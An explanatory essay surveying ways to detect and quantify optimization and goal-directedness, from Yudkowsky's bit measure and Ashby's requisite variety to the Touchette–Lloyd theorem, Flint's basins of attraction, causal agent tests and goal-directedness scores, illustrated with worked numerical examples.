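Any result can score highly if someone ranks it as the best outcome after seeing it. If a person tosses a coin 30 times and then declares that the exact sequence was the goal, the tosses score 30 bits. With continuous states the score is infinite, because each state has a default probability of zero. One of Armstrong's commenters considered scoring each system against every possible goal and keeping the highest score. He saw that every system's goal would then be to obey the laws of physics, and every system would achieve it perfectly.

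Yudkowsky counts the bits needed to state the goal. Treating something as an optimizer is worthwhile only if describing its goal and power shortens the whole account of events. If the goal is a random sequence of 30 coin tosses, specifying it takes 30 bits, which cancels the 30 bits that the goal explains.

Altair's *Draft: Detecting optimization* (2023) reaches a similar answer through probability. Suppose someone sees 20 heads in a row and thought beforehand that one coin in 10,000 always lands heads. A fair coin produces this sequence about once in a million attempts, so the odds are about 105 to 1 that the coin isn't fair. A jumbled sequence is just as improbable for a fair coin. But there are about a million possible sequences, and if the one-in-10,000 prior is spread evenly over coins rigged to produce each of them, the odds stay at 10,000 to 1 that the coin is fair. Altair proposes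 giving more prior probability to goals with low Kolmogorov complexity, which a short program can specify. This would also detect less obvious patterns, such as the binary digits of pi.

Dingle and Hutter (2026) argue in *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization* that, under certain circumstances, the best and worst solutions to a problem are more likely than others to have low complexity. This gives some independent support for expecting simple targets. But a simple result can also arise without an optimizer, as the structure of a salt crystal does.

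A high score is also weaker evidence of optimization than it looks. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* points out that the score has to be compared with what an optimizer would have achieved, as well as with what chance would have. If any optimizer in the situation would have reached at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits is evidence against the presence of one, even though chance would do that well only once in 1,024 attempts.

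Keeping water in a bottle is a simple goal, so a penalty for complicated goals doesn't exclude a bottle cap. Yudkowsky excludes it by also requiring that there be no better description that avoids talking about optimization. It is enough to say that a coin always lands heads, or that the cap is rigid and watertight. He acknowledges that this condition depends on the observer, because a sufficiently powerful mind could describe a human as a set of moving parts.

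Filan objects to this dependence. Anyone who has a program's source code can calculate its behaviour mechanically, so by this test the program would no longer count as an optimizer for them. His example is the UCB algorithm, a standard rule for choosing among slot machines whose payouts are unknown. He can understand how a device running UCB works down to the physical level, and could build another, but the device still seems to him to be carrying out an optimization algorithm.

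## Can the information a process uses show that it is more than a barrier?

The information a process uses can sometimes show that it is more than a barrier. A barrier such as a bottle cap does the same thing wherever the water is, while a thermostat's action depends on the temperature. If a process narrows a future further than any process could without responding to the system's state, it must be responding to that state, and several theorems set a minimum on the information it uses. A process that narrows a future no further than a barrier would may still be an optimizer.

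### Requisite variety

The oldest of these results is the law of requisite variety. Ashby introduced it as a game between a disturbance, D, and a regulator, R. D picks a row of a table, R sees the row and picks a column, and the entry at that row and column is the outcome. R's goal is to get the same outcome every time. In the example that *Cybernetics • Requisite Variety* reproduces, R can always do this by choosing the column to suit the row, such as β for row 1 and α for row 2.

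A regulator with too few replies can't do this. Suppose a storm leaves a wheel in any of 12 positions, and a caretaker can turn it back by 0, 3, 6 or 9 positions. She can always bring it to position 0, 1 or 2, but she can't reduce the final positions to fewer than three. A given turn never takes two starting positions to the same place, so each final position can account for at most four starting positions, one for each turn. Twelve starting positions therefore need at least 12/4 = 3 final ones. In bits, the law is

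V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses),

which here gives 3.58 − 2 = 1.58 bits. The Cybernetics Society quotes Ashby's more picturesque version, "only variety can destroy variety".

The law assumes that the same response to two different disturbances produces two different outcomes. This fails if the system itself merges disturbances. Suppose a spring first pulls the wheel to the nearest of four notches, at positions 0, 3, 6 and 9. Each notch catches three positions, and the caretaker can then always return the wheel to 0. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* calls such an effect buffering and subtracts a further term for it, K:

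V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses) − K.

With the spring, K is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, and the lower limit falls to zero. One bit of buffering lowers this limit exactly as much as one bit of response. The final variety alone therefore can't show whether a spring or a caretaker produced it, but someone who knows how much the spring can buffer may be able to tell that something else contributed.

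*Ashby Ch 11*, a summary of the chapter on the law, stresses that no experiment could overthrow the law, because it concerns only which arrangements of a table are possible. The law also depends only on how many responses there are, not on whether they suit the disturbances. If the caretaker picked one of her four turns at random, she would still have 2 bits of variety, but the wheel could end up in any of its 12 positions.

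### The Touchette–Lloyd theorem

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a bound that takes the match between state and response into account. Let X be the state of a system before a controller acts, A the controller's action, and Y the state afterwards. Then

H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X;A),

where B is the largest reduction in entropy that any blind policy can achieve from any starting distribution. The mutual information I(X;A) measures how much the action depends on the state, and it is zero for a blind policy. Each bit that a controller gathers can therefore reduce the system's entropy by at most one bit beyond what is possible blindly.

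Earplugs, for example, reduce noise without any information about it, because they turn many different sounds into near silence. Their whole effect falls under B. The same is true of a bottle cap, which has only one action, so I(X;A) is zero. Active noise-cancelling headphones pick up the incoming sound with a microphone and play an inverted copy of it. If they played a fixed sound instead, each possible noise would become a different noise and there would be as many possible noises as before, so the cancelling works only because the headphones use information about the incoming sound.

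When actions have no random effects, B is the logarithm of the largest number of states that any single action merges into one. Turning the wheel merges no positions, so B is zero. A caretaker who reduces 12 equally likely positions to three equally likely ones must therefore have at least 2 bits of information about where the wheel was.

In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd (2004) give a short proof whose main idea is to treat a sighted policy as a collection of blind ones.

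1. Take any action a and consider only the occasions when the policy chooses it. The states on those occasions have their own distribution, p(x|a). From there, the policy has the same effect as a blind policy that always chooses a, so it can reduce the entropy by at most B: H(X|a) − H(Y|a) ≤ B.
2. Average over the actions, weighting each by how often the policy chooses it. This gives H(X|A) − H(Y|A) ≤ B.
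3. Knowing the action never increases the average uncertainty about the result, so H(Y) ≥ H(Y|A). Together with step 2, this gives H(Y) ≥ H(X|A) − B.
4. Subtract both sides from H(X). The result is H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + H(X) − H(X|A), and the last two terms are I(X;A).

A controller can reach the bound exactly. Suppose a switch is equally likely to be up or down, and a controller can flip it or leave it alone, so B is zero. The controller's sensor misreads the switch 10% of the time, so it provides 0.53 bits. If the controller flips the switch whenever the sensor reads "up", the switch ends up down 90% of the time. Its entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47, a reduction of 0.53 bits.

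B can be negative if every available action spreads the states out, as in chaotic systems. For example, if the rule doubles a number and keeps the fractional part, a controller that can only nudge the number slightly has to gather at least one bit per step to stop the range of possible values from growing. For repeated control, Touchette and Lloyd make every term conditional on the earlier actions, so that the theorem counts only what the controller has newly learned.

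### A guessing game

A computer picks a five-bit string at random, and a player types in her own. If the two match, the computer prints 00000, and otherwise it prints the string it picked. The player wants the printed string to have as little entropy as possible.

If she can't see any of the computer's string, her best choice is to type any string except 00000, which lowers the entropy by only about 0.06 bits, from 5 to 4.94. B is larger than this reduction because it allows for other starting distributions. Any fixed guess merges only two strings, the guessed one and 00000, so B is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. The player would achieve a 1-bit reduction if the computer picked only 00000 or 11111, with equal probability, and she always typed 11111.

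Suppose she sees the first four bits, copies them and adds a 1. She matches the computer's string half the time. The computer therefore prints 00000 in 17 cases out of 32 and each of the other 15 strings that end in 0 in one case out of 32. This makes the entropy 2.83 bits, a reduction of 2.17 bits. Subtracting B shows that she used at least 1.17 bits, though she actually used 4.

Part of the gap comes from step 3 of the proof. When the player guesses wrong, the printed string reveals which four bits she saw, so the result still contains information about her action. *Proof Explained*, a guide to the theorem, points out that replacing H(Y) with H(Y|A) tightens the bound. Here that raises it to 3.06 bits, but it requires a record of her actions, and anyone with that record and the computer's strings can usually calculate the mutual information directly.

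Another remedy is to test the player on better-chosen strings. If the computer picks only from the 16 strings that end in 1, her guess is always right, and the entropy falls from 4 bits to zero. The bound is then 3 bits. The bound is also tighter in a harsher version of the game, where a wrong guess makes the computer print a random string other than 00000.

| After a wrong guess | Computer picks from | Entropy before and after | B | Minimum information |
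|---|---|---|---|---|
| It prints its own string | All 32 strings | 5 and 2.83 bits | 1 bit | 1.17 bits |
| It prints its own string | The 16 ending in 1 | 4 and 0 bits | 1 bit | 3 bits |
| It prints a random string | All 32 strings | 5 and 3.48 bits | 0 bits | 1.52 bits |
| It prints a random string | The 16 ending in 1 | 4 and 0 bits | 0 bits | 4 bits |

The player follows the same policy and has 4 bits of information in all four rows. The rows differ in how much ignorance would hurt a player's results and how well the test detects that ignorance. The theorem is useful as a test because it requires only the rules of the game and the distributions before and after, so an observer need not look inside the player or watch what she types.

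Having information doesn't guarantee any narrowing. In the first version of the game, a player who saw all five bits and typed the opposite of each would never match the computer's string. Her action would have 5 bits of mutual information with that string, but the entropy wouldn't fall.

### Why the blind comparison covers every start

The inequality fails under the more natural comparison, between a sighted policy and the best blind policy from the same starting distribution. In the harsher game, suppose the computer picks 11110 or 11111 with equal probability. A player who sees the last bit can always match the string, so she uses 1 bit of information to reduce the entropy from 1 bit to zero. A blind player matches half the time and otherwise gets a random string, which raises the overall entropy to 3.48 bits, so the best blind reduction from this start is −2.48 bits. If B were −2.48 bits,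 the theorem would limit the sighted player's reduction to −2.48 + 1 = −1.48 bits, but she achieves a reduction of 1 bit.

The reason is in step 1 of the proof. A player who sees the string can make each guess only when it will work. Whenever she types 11111, the computer's string is 11111, so the starting distribution in those cases differs from the original. B has to cover these narrower distributions too. When the starting string is certain, a blind player can guess correctly every time, which raises B to zero.

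This makes the theorem true, but it also favors blind policies, because B counts starts that may never occur in practice. The next theorem avoids this by comparing a policy with a blind version of itself.

### The do-divergence theorem

Suppose an agent makes an observation O and takes an action A, and the two together lead to an outcome Y. Its blind twin takes each action just as often, but without regard to the observation. In Pearl's notation, the twin's outcomes have the distribution P(Y|do(A)). The do-divergence theorem limits how far the agent's outcomes can depart from the twin's:

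D( P(Y) ‖ P(Y|do(A)) ) ≤ I(A;O).

The proof uses the fact that ignoring some of the variables never increases a KL divergence. The divergence between the two distributions of Y is therefore at most the divergence between the two joint distributions of Y, A and O. Each joint distribution is the product of the probability of the observation, the probability of the action, and the probability of the outcome given both. Only the second factor differs, being P(A|O) for the agent and P(A) for its twin. The other two cancel, so the divergence between the joint distributions is the average of log₂ ( P(A|O)/P(A) ), which is the mutual information.

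James Clerk Maxwell's demon is the classic application. A wall divides a box of gas in two, and a demon opens a door in the wall only to let molecules into the right half. Eventually all n molecules are on the right. If the demon opened the door equally often without looking, each molecule would be on the right about half the time, and all n would be there with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The divergence is therefore n bits. For the demon to sort 100 molecules, its actions must share at least 100 bits of information with its observations.

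One could approximate the blind twin of noise-cancelling headphones by playing the cancelling sound they produced on yesterday's flight. That sound is typical of their output but unrelated to today's noise, so it makes the cabin louder. This is a version of the scrambled baseline, which keeps the actions the same overall and changes only their timing.

In the harsher guessing game with two possible strings, the sighted player always gets 00000 and her twin gets it half the time. The divergence is 1 bit, which equals the information she uses, although the difference in entropy is 3.48 bits. In the milder game with all 32 strings, by the theorem, the player who sees four bits uses at least 1.64 bits, compared with the 1.17 found earlier.

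The theorem identifies processes that respond to information, whether or not the response is useful. If the headphones were wired backwards, so that they added a copy of the noise instead of subtracting it, their output would still depend on what the microphone picked up. The results would still differ from the twin's, but they would be worse. A theorem needs to include a goal to rule out such devices.

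### Aiming at a goal

Replacing entropy with expected utility in the Touchette–Lloyd theorem makes the information term useless. Some combination of a starting state and an action gives the largest possible gain in utility. A blind policy can achieve this gain if that starting state is certain, and no sighted policy can average more. Since B is the best blind gain over every possible start, it is already at least as large as the gain from any sighted policy.

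An extension from August 2026 keeps the starting distribution fixed and uses a goal distribution G, which gives the probability that each outcome ought to have. A policy's loss is D(G‖P), where P is the distribution of outcomes it produces. (The target in Wentworth's decomposition comes second instead.) The extension shows that

I ≥ loss of the best blind policy − loss of this policy − a correction,

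where I is the mutual information between the policy's actions and the state of the world. The correction disappears if the policy achieves the goal exactly. The comparison policy can also have part of the information, in which case I counts only what the policy knows beyond that part.

For example, suppose it rains half the time and someone has to run an errand. They can go out with an umbrella, go out without one, or stay at home. They succeed only if they go out with an umbrella when it rains or without one when it doesn't, and the goal is to succeed every time. Without looking at the weather, they can succeed at most half the time, so the best blind loss is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. Someone who looks and succeeds 99% of the time has a loss of 0.01 bits.

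The original theorem can't show that this person looked outside. The weather has an entropy of 1 bit and the result has an entropy of 0.08 bits, a reduction of 0.92 bits. But somebody who always stays at home fails every time, which is perfectly predictable and reduces the entropy by the full 1 bit. B is the maximum reduction over all blind policies, including this unwanted one, so it is 1 bit, and the theorem sets no positive minimum on the information.

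The umbrella example also shows that the correction is necessary. The two losses differ by about 0.99 bits, but a policy can succeed 99% of the time with only 0.92 bits of information. The do-divergence theorem gives this minimum correctly, because the blind twin of anyone who runs the errand succeeds at most half the time.

The August 2026 work also considers a service with six possible faults and five repairs, where at least one repair works for each fault. Suppose, for illustration, the faults are equally likely, the first repair fixes three of them, and the others fix one each. A technician who always picks a working repair has a loss of zero. The best blind policy is to try the first repair every time, which works half the time and has a loss of 1 bit. The technician must therefore have at least 1 bit of information about the fault.

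The technician reduces the uncertainty from log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits to zero. A blind policy can achieve almost the same reduction by always failing. If the fault is always one of the five that a certain repair can't fix, choosing that repair makes the result certain to be "still broken", which removes log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of uncertainty. Subtracting this from 2.58 bits, the original theorem shows only that the technician uses at least 0.26 bits of information. The true amount is at least 1.79 bits, so both bounds are low, but the bound that includes a goal is much closer.

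Finding the best blind loss can be hard when there are many actions. The extension includes a procedure similar to the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, except that each round favours the actions that produce the desired outcomes more often than average. With the simple numbers above, the probability of the first repair rises from 20% to 43%, then 69%, 87% and 95%. The procedure has a limit on its remaining error and needs no information about the policy under test.

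A goal distribution can be broad. A poker player may need to mix raising, calling and folding in certain proportions, because an opponent could exploit a player who always did the same thing. But an observer has to know the goal to use a goal distribution. The original theorem doesn't require this knowledge, which is an advantage when the question is whether a system has a goal at all.

### How one bit can unlock many

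A lock seems to be a counterexample to the idea that each bit of information allows at most one bit of narrowing. Suppose a machine has a 50-bit password and a million-bit register with unknown contents. If an operator enters the right password, the machine copies the rest of the entry into the register; otherwise, it does nothing. An operator who learns the password can set the register to all zeros, which removes a million bits of uncertainty, while one who has to guess will almost certainly change nothing.

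Locks have the same effect on choice. Knowing the password raises an operator's empowerment over the register from about a billionth of a bit to a million bits, because a guess succeeds only once in 2⁵⁰ attempts. If the password is only one bit long, a guess works half the time, but learning the password still raises empowerment from about half a million bits to a million. Wentworth had asked whether one observed bit could add at most one bit of optimization, measured in this way, and the lock shows that it can add arbitrarily many.

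The Touchette–Lloyd theorem still holds. Copying a message into the register merges every possible content into one, and a blind policy can do this if the starting distribution makes the password certain. B is therefore a million bits, so the theorem only requires the narrowing of a million bits to be at most a million plus 50. Under the theorem, the narrowing counts as the machine's, which is reasonable because the machine does the overwriting and the operator only decides whether and how to use it.

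The do-divergence theorem gives a more useful figure. The operator's blind twin, who enters random passwords, gets a register full of zeros about once in 2⁵⁰ attempts, so the divergence is 50 bits, exactly the information in the password. Each bit the agent observes can at most halve how often the blind twin would match the agent's result, but a result the twin rarely matches can still be as narrow as the machinery allows.

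*One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* examines whether locks could exist in a world with reversible physics, where nothing can overwrite the old contents. Its simplest lock compares two bits and, if they are equal, swaps two others. This takes three controlled swaps and two bits of "fuel", which start in known states and end effectively random. Known bits can move into the target only if unknown bits move out, so those known bits must already exist somewhere.

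The operator also has to know how the lock works. In a world of a million bits, each address takes 20 bits to write down. An instruction that compares two bits and swaps two others contains four addresses, so a lock that swaps 1,000 pairs would take 80,000 bits to describe if every swap needed its own instruction. Because the swaps follow a regular pattern, a loop can describe them in about 90 bits. The operator therefore has to know more than the 50-bit password, and this extra information is small only if the laws of the world are regular.

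A commenter gives the example of someone who learns the password of a leading player in an online game. The password gives them control of the player's vast resources, but only because they already know a lot about the game. On this view, the operator's total knowledge, not just the password, accounts for the narrowing. According to the post, this is true when knowledge of the rules is written out in full, but doubtful as a general law once the description has been compressed.

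### Simple devices and careful plans

A toilet cistern's float valve, which consists of a float, a lever and a stopper, uses information without being an agent in any ordinary sense. Suppose the water level is equally likely to be anywhere in a 16-centimetre range, and the valve brings it to within a one-centimetre range. If each setting of the valve adds a fixed amount of water, B is zero, so by the theorem the valve uses at least log₂ 16 = 4 bits. This is as much as the player in the guessing game used.

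Touchette and Lloyd analyse devices of this kind, which engineers call proportional controllers because the correction is proportional to the measured error. Some use information better than others. Suppose the sensor's errors vary as widely as the level itself, and both follow a bell curve. A reading then gives half a bit of information. A controller that corrects for the full reading replaces the original uncertainty with the sensor's error, so the entropy doesn't fall. If it corrects for only half the reading, the entropy falls by the full half bit. A controller can therefore make full use of its information just because its lever is the right length.

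Mutual information also doesn't show where the information came from. A streetlamp on a timer can have nearly 1 bit of mutual information with daylight, although it has no light sensor. It lights up at the right times because someone set the timer to match sunset.

The opposite case is an optimizer that makes no current observation. Suppose an engineer knows exactly where a space probe is and how its engine behaves. She calculates a sequence of burns that will land it at a chosen site, and the probe carries them out without sensors. I(X;A) is zero because it can't exceed the entropy of the starting state, which is zero. Choosing the burns may have required an enormous search, but the theorem doesn't account for it. The engineer needed knowledge of the dynamics, and *Proof Explained* lists a theorem about such knowledge as an open problem.

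In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) prove a result of this kind for a world with n states and m actions whose rules of motion are unknown, with every possible set of rules equally likely. A deterministic policy that earns the most reward carries exactly n log₂ m bits of information about those rules. With ten states and four actions, this is 20 bits. The result holds for any reward that isn't the same in every state.

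The formula follows from symmetry between the actions. Before anyone knows the rules, nothing distinguishes one action from another in any state, so each of the mⁿ possible policies is equally likely to be the best. Learning which one is best therefore provides log₂ mⁿ bits. This figure assumes that all rules are equally likely, and it could be different in a world with more regular laws. It also measures the information in the finished policy, not in the process that found it, so a printed list of the best actions would contain the same 20 bits as the agent that worked them out.

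## Can perturbing or retargeting a process show that it is optimizing?

Perturbing a process can show that it steers towards a target, but a ball rolling into a valley passes the same test. Changing the process's target, or the effects of its actions, distinguishes optimizing from non-optimizing processes in more cases. All these tests require someone to interfere with the process, whereas the theorems about information require only the states before and after.

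### A broad basin and a small target

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to reach a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set, its basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way. The system includes both the optimizer and the thing it works on.

Flint's first example is a short program that calculates √2. It keeps an estimate x and repeatedly moves it downhill on the function (x² − 2)², which is lowest where x² = 2:

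new x = x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2).

If someone pauses the program and overwrites an estimate of 1.3 with 5, the next steps bring it back towards 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. With this step size, every estimate between 0 and about 15.9 leads to √2, so the basin is somewhat narrower than Flint's description, which allows any number as the first guess. An estimate of −1 leads to −√2, exactly 0 never moves, and 30 overshoots further with each step until the numbers overflow.

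Some systems have no such tendency. If someone moves one billiard ball while the others are still rolling, they all come to rest in different places than they otherwise would have. A satellite that gets a small push doesn't return to its old orbit.

### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Robustness is one of three properties Flint uses to describe optimizing systems. It is how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb, and how large they can be. A ball in a valley still reaches the bottom if someone shoves it, but a barrier across the slope stops it. A robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier. Flint therefore considers the ball and robot together a stronger optimizing system than the ball alone, and sees the difference as one of degree.

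Duality is how clearly a system divides into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. The system of the robot and the ball divides clearly, but a tree does not, even though it is very robust. A tree keeps growing after losing a branch and can sprout again after its trunk is cut through.

A system is retargetable if a tiny change can give it a different target while leaving it an optimizing system. Changing a few bits in the robot's memory could make it carry the ball to the highest point instead of the lowest. Retargeting the ball alone would require reshaping the valley. A tree is an intermediate case, because changing the shape of its leaves would take the same genetic change in all its cells. The square-root program is easy to retarget, because replacing the 2 in x² − 2 with a 3 makes it calculate √3.

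### The bottle cap and the evaporating water

Flint's definition excludes the bottle cap. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target set is as large as the basin. If someone moves a molecule outside, nothing brings it back. Flint notes that this second reason restates the first, since a system that retrieved stray molecules would have a larger basin.

Under this definition, a person earning money and the economy together form an optimizing system, and Filan's liver is a necessary part of it. Flint thinks that asking whether the liver is the optimizer is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. This avoids the absurdity of calling the liver an optimizer, but it doesn't help with Filan's original worry about finding an optimizer inside a larger system.

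A reader objected that water evaporates, so an upturned cap with water in it tends to end up dry wherever the drops start. In a sealed box, the vapour might even condense into a puddle no more disordered than the original water, so one couldn't dismiss the case as a mere increase in entropy. Flint replied that his example was about a cap on a bottle. But he accepted that a container built to evaporate water from anywhere inside it and condense it at the centre would be an optimizing system, just as a ball rolling downhill is. The ordinary cap therefore doesn't count because it only keeps water where it already was, whereas an equally simple object that gathered water would count.

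### Turning the definition into measurements

The most direct measurement compares the size of the basin with the size of the target:

log₂ ( states in the basin / states in the target ).

In the room of a million cells, the capped bottle scores log₂ (1,000/1,000), or 0 bits. A dehumidifier that draws water from anywhere in the room into a bottle of the same size scores log₂ (1,000,000/1,000), or 9.97 bits. The cap's constraint was also 9.97 bits, but that figure compared two futures, while this score compares the beginning and end of one. The universe as a whole tends towards maximum disorder, but it scores close to 0 bits because that target already includes nearly all possible states.

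The score still depends on how one describes the states. A program that sets a 32-bit variable to zero scores 32 bits, and one that zeroes a 1,000-bit variable scores 1,000, though its task is hardly any harder.

A second measurement is the share of perturbations a system survives. Conway's Game of Life, a simulated grid of cells, allows an exact count. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. A two-by-two block of live cells never changes, so it is a rough counterpart of the bottle cap. The block repairs itself in one step after losing any one of its four cells. Switching on any one of the twelve cells around it makes the block either disappear (in eight cases) or turn into a different stable shape (in four). The block survives 4 of these 16 changes, which makes it a weak optimizing system for staying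 a block.

A single percentage can hide important facts about a more complicated system. Suppose a tester shoves the ball in the valley in ten trials, puts up a barrier in another ten and reverses the robot's goal in the last ten. The ball with the robot reaches the bottom in 20 of the 30 trials. The ball alone also reaches it in 20, because it fails only at the barriers and has no robot to tamper with. But with the robot, the ball succeeds in all 20 trials that disturb the ball or the valley, and in none of the ten that disturb the robot. The gap between those two success rates is also a rough measure of duality.

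The third measurement is the number of targets that a small change can reach. If the robot stores the ball's destination as a ten-bit number, changing one bit can give it any of 10 other destinations, and changing two can give it any of 45 more. Being this easy to retarget limits the robot's robustness, since a stray electrical fault can change a bit as easily as a tester can.

A process that fails a perturbation test may still be optimizing. A commenter describes a program that finds a function's lowest point in one step, by working out algebraically where the slope is zero. It has no intermediate estimate to perturb, yet most people would call it an optimizer. A retargeting test works better here, because the program finds a different minimum when given a different function.

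### Is every attractor an optimizer?

In mathematics, an attractor is a set of states that a system tends towards from a range of starting points. Flint acknowledges that optimizing systems are very close to systems with attractors, and Vanessa Kosoy argues in a review of *The ground of optimization* that they are the same thing. She considers the clause about disturbances redundant, because a disturbed system still heads for its target unless the disturbance has pushed it outside the range of states that lead there.

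This is correct if a state describes everything, including every bit in the robot's memory. In practice, a tester might describe the basin only by the ball's position. Disturbing something else can then reveal a weakness that trying every starting position would miss.

*Defining optimization* accepts that attractors are optimizers and treats agents as the more interesting kind. Flint accepts this too, and agrees that a large planet pulling in smaller ones would qualify, but he doesn't think his definition defines agency.

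Kosoy wants agency to require learning as well as optimization. An agent can steer towards an outcome in many worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in. She is concerned with the dangers of AI, and objects that a study of the risks from optimizing systems in general would have to include pandemics and runaway global warming, which need very different solutions.

Calling a rolling ball a weak optimizer is harmless, but simple attractors don't always get low scores. Enlarging the valley increases the ball's score without limit, so it could easily exceed the score of a clever robot that works in a small room. The size of the basin also doesn't capture Kosoy's requirement. If balls rolled uphill, the ball alone would never reach the bottom of the valley, while a robot that could learn might work out how to get it there.

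### Small compared with what?

Flint's requirement that the target be small is puzzling if size means probability. Suppose a vase could be in any of 256 places, and a robot puts it in one of them 99% of the time. Anyone who knows about the robot would be almost certain the vase will end up there, so by that measure the target isn't small. Some researchers raised this problem while trying to connect Flint's definition with the theory of rational choice, and doubted that the target had to be small.

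A commenter replied that the target's smallness should be measured with the robot absent or acting at random. The vase then has a 1 in 256 chance of being in the chosen place, which makes the target 8 bits small, and the robot raises that chance to 99%. The researchers answered that it can be hard to say what would happen without the optimizer. They found it easier when nobody is sure whether an optimizer is present, because its absence then already has a probability.

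The commenter's reply solves the puzzle, since a result can be unlikely in one situation and likely in another. But the definition then needs a baseline, as Yudkowsky's measure does. Counting the states in the basin and the target removes that need, though the count depends on how one divides up the states.

### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its way of acting if its actions influenced the world differently. It introduces this causal test with the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow of water as well as any device could, but it would have been no different if the pipe had been wider.

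In the main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves the way it chose with 75% probability and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with 90% probability and on the left otherwise. Going right gets the mouse the cheese 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time. The experimenter changes how slippery the ice is, where the cheese is likely to be, or both, and sees whether the mouse changes its choice.

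| Mouse goes where it chose | Cheese is on the right | Success going right | Success going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% |

A mouse that wants the cheese should switch to the left in the middle two rows and go right in the last. It first needs a chance to learn about the change, for example through many trials under the new conditions.

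Two further interventions show why the mouse adapts. If the experimenter puts the mouse on a random square regardless of what it chooses, an agent no longer has a reason to respond to where the cheese is. A system that still responded would be doing so for some reason other than the effects of its choice. If the experimenter instead hands out cheese regardless of the mouse's position, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that a procedure built from such interventions correctly identifies which variables are decisions and which are goals, under assumptions that include agents always responding in the best possible way.

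One objection to using retargetability to find the agent within a system is that intervening on almost anything changes the outcome. Moving a barrier in a valley might change where a ball ends up, but the barrier isn't an agent. A proposed test is whether the part in question adapts when its effects change.

By this test, a finished thermostat isn't an agent. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches the cooler on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues take this to show that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. By the same reasoning, a bottle cap and its manufacturer together count as an agent, because the manufacturer would have made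 a wider cap for a wider bottle. A stone that rolled into the mouth of a spring was not produced by a process that would have adapted it to a different opening. The test attributes the cap's apparent purpose to its manufacturer, which seems right, but the result depends on how much of an object's history one includes.

The result also depends on which variables the model includes. If the model of the mouse left out the cheese, the test would identify the mouse's position as the mouse's goal.

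### How well a goal predicts behaviour

The causal test gives a yes or no answer. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure degrees of goal-directedness by how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a goal than by guessing at random. Their model of an agent with utility function u gives each action a in situation s the probability

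π(a|s) = exp( β × expected utility of a in s ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 and β describes how competently the agent pursues u. At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it settles on the best action. For each level of competence, this model assumes nothing beyond the average utility the agent achieves. With m possible actions, the goal-directedness of a single decision is

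the maximum over β of the average of [ log₂ π(a|s) − log₂ (1/m) ],

where the average runs over what the system actually does.

In the paper's version of the mouse example, the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can tell which side it is on. The mouse runs towards the cheese 80% of the time. A random guess gives each direction a probability of one half, so the average surprise is 1 bit per move. With the best setting of β, the predicted probability of running towards the cheese is exactly 80%, and the average surprise falls to 0.72 bits. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.28 bits (0.19 in the paper, which uses natural logarithms). A mouse that always runs towards the cheese scores 1 bit.

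A bottle cap has only one action, so there is nothing to predict and its goal-directedness is zero. A system also scores zero for any goal it can't affect. Doubling all the utilities halves the best β and leaves the score unchanged, so the measure avoids the problem of scale in Wentworth's decomposition. However, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit. The paper suggests making the score negative for any system that does worse than chance.

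MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a grid of four rows and ten columns, where an agent must reach a corner while wind sometimes blows it towards a cliff. As they made the agent act more randomly, its goal-directedness fell towards zero. They then enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four along each edge. Goal-directedness towards the larger goal also fell, even though the agent still acted optimally, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that the agent is trying.

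When the program searched for the utility function that best explained the behaviour, the score stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the one it was given explained its behaviour better.

The search has to exclude some goals, because any system with fixed rules gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. The paper therefore recommends measuring goals over outcomes instead of actions. A low score may only mean that the outcomes considered did not include the right one.

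A system can also score high and still fail the causal test. The streetlamp on a timer is on when it is dark and off when it is light, so the goal of lighting dark streets predicts its behaviour almost perfectly. But if sunset came three hours earlier, the lamp would still turn on at the old time. MacDermott and his co-authors acknowledge that their measure covers only the conditions in which the system has been observed, and suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might distinguish a system's true goals from ones that merely fit its behaviour.

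### Survival, control and false choices

A system can survive disturbances without having any control. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) separates survival from control in simulated worlds small enough to calculate exactly. In the simplest one, the state changes over time but only one action is ever available. Its empowerment over one, two and three steps is zero by definition, because a channel with a single possible input can't carry information. Any system with no choice of action, such as a bottle cap, would also have zero empowerment, so the result is a check on the calculation.

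The main simulation is more informative. A system moves around a ring and suffers random damage, and its actions, including repairs, use up a limited budget. Tsiokos finds the states from which the right actions guarantee that the system keeps some budget in reserve. The standard version, which includes repairs, has 64 such states and a median empowerment over two steps of 1.66 bits. Without repairs, there are no such states. Another feature makes the effect of a move depend on when the system makes it, so going left and then right can lead somewhere different from going right and then left. Switching this off leaves all 64 states but lowers the median empowerment to 1.12 bits, meaning the system has less control over where it ends up.

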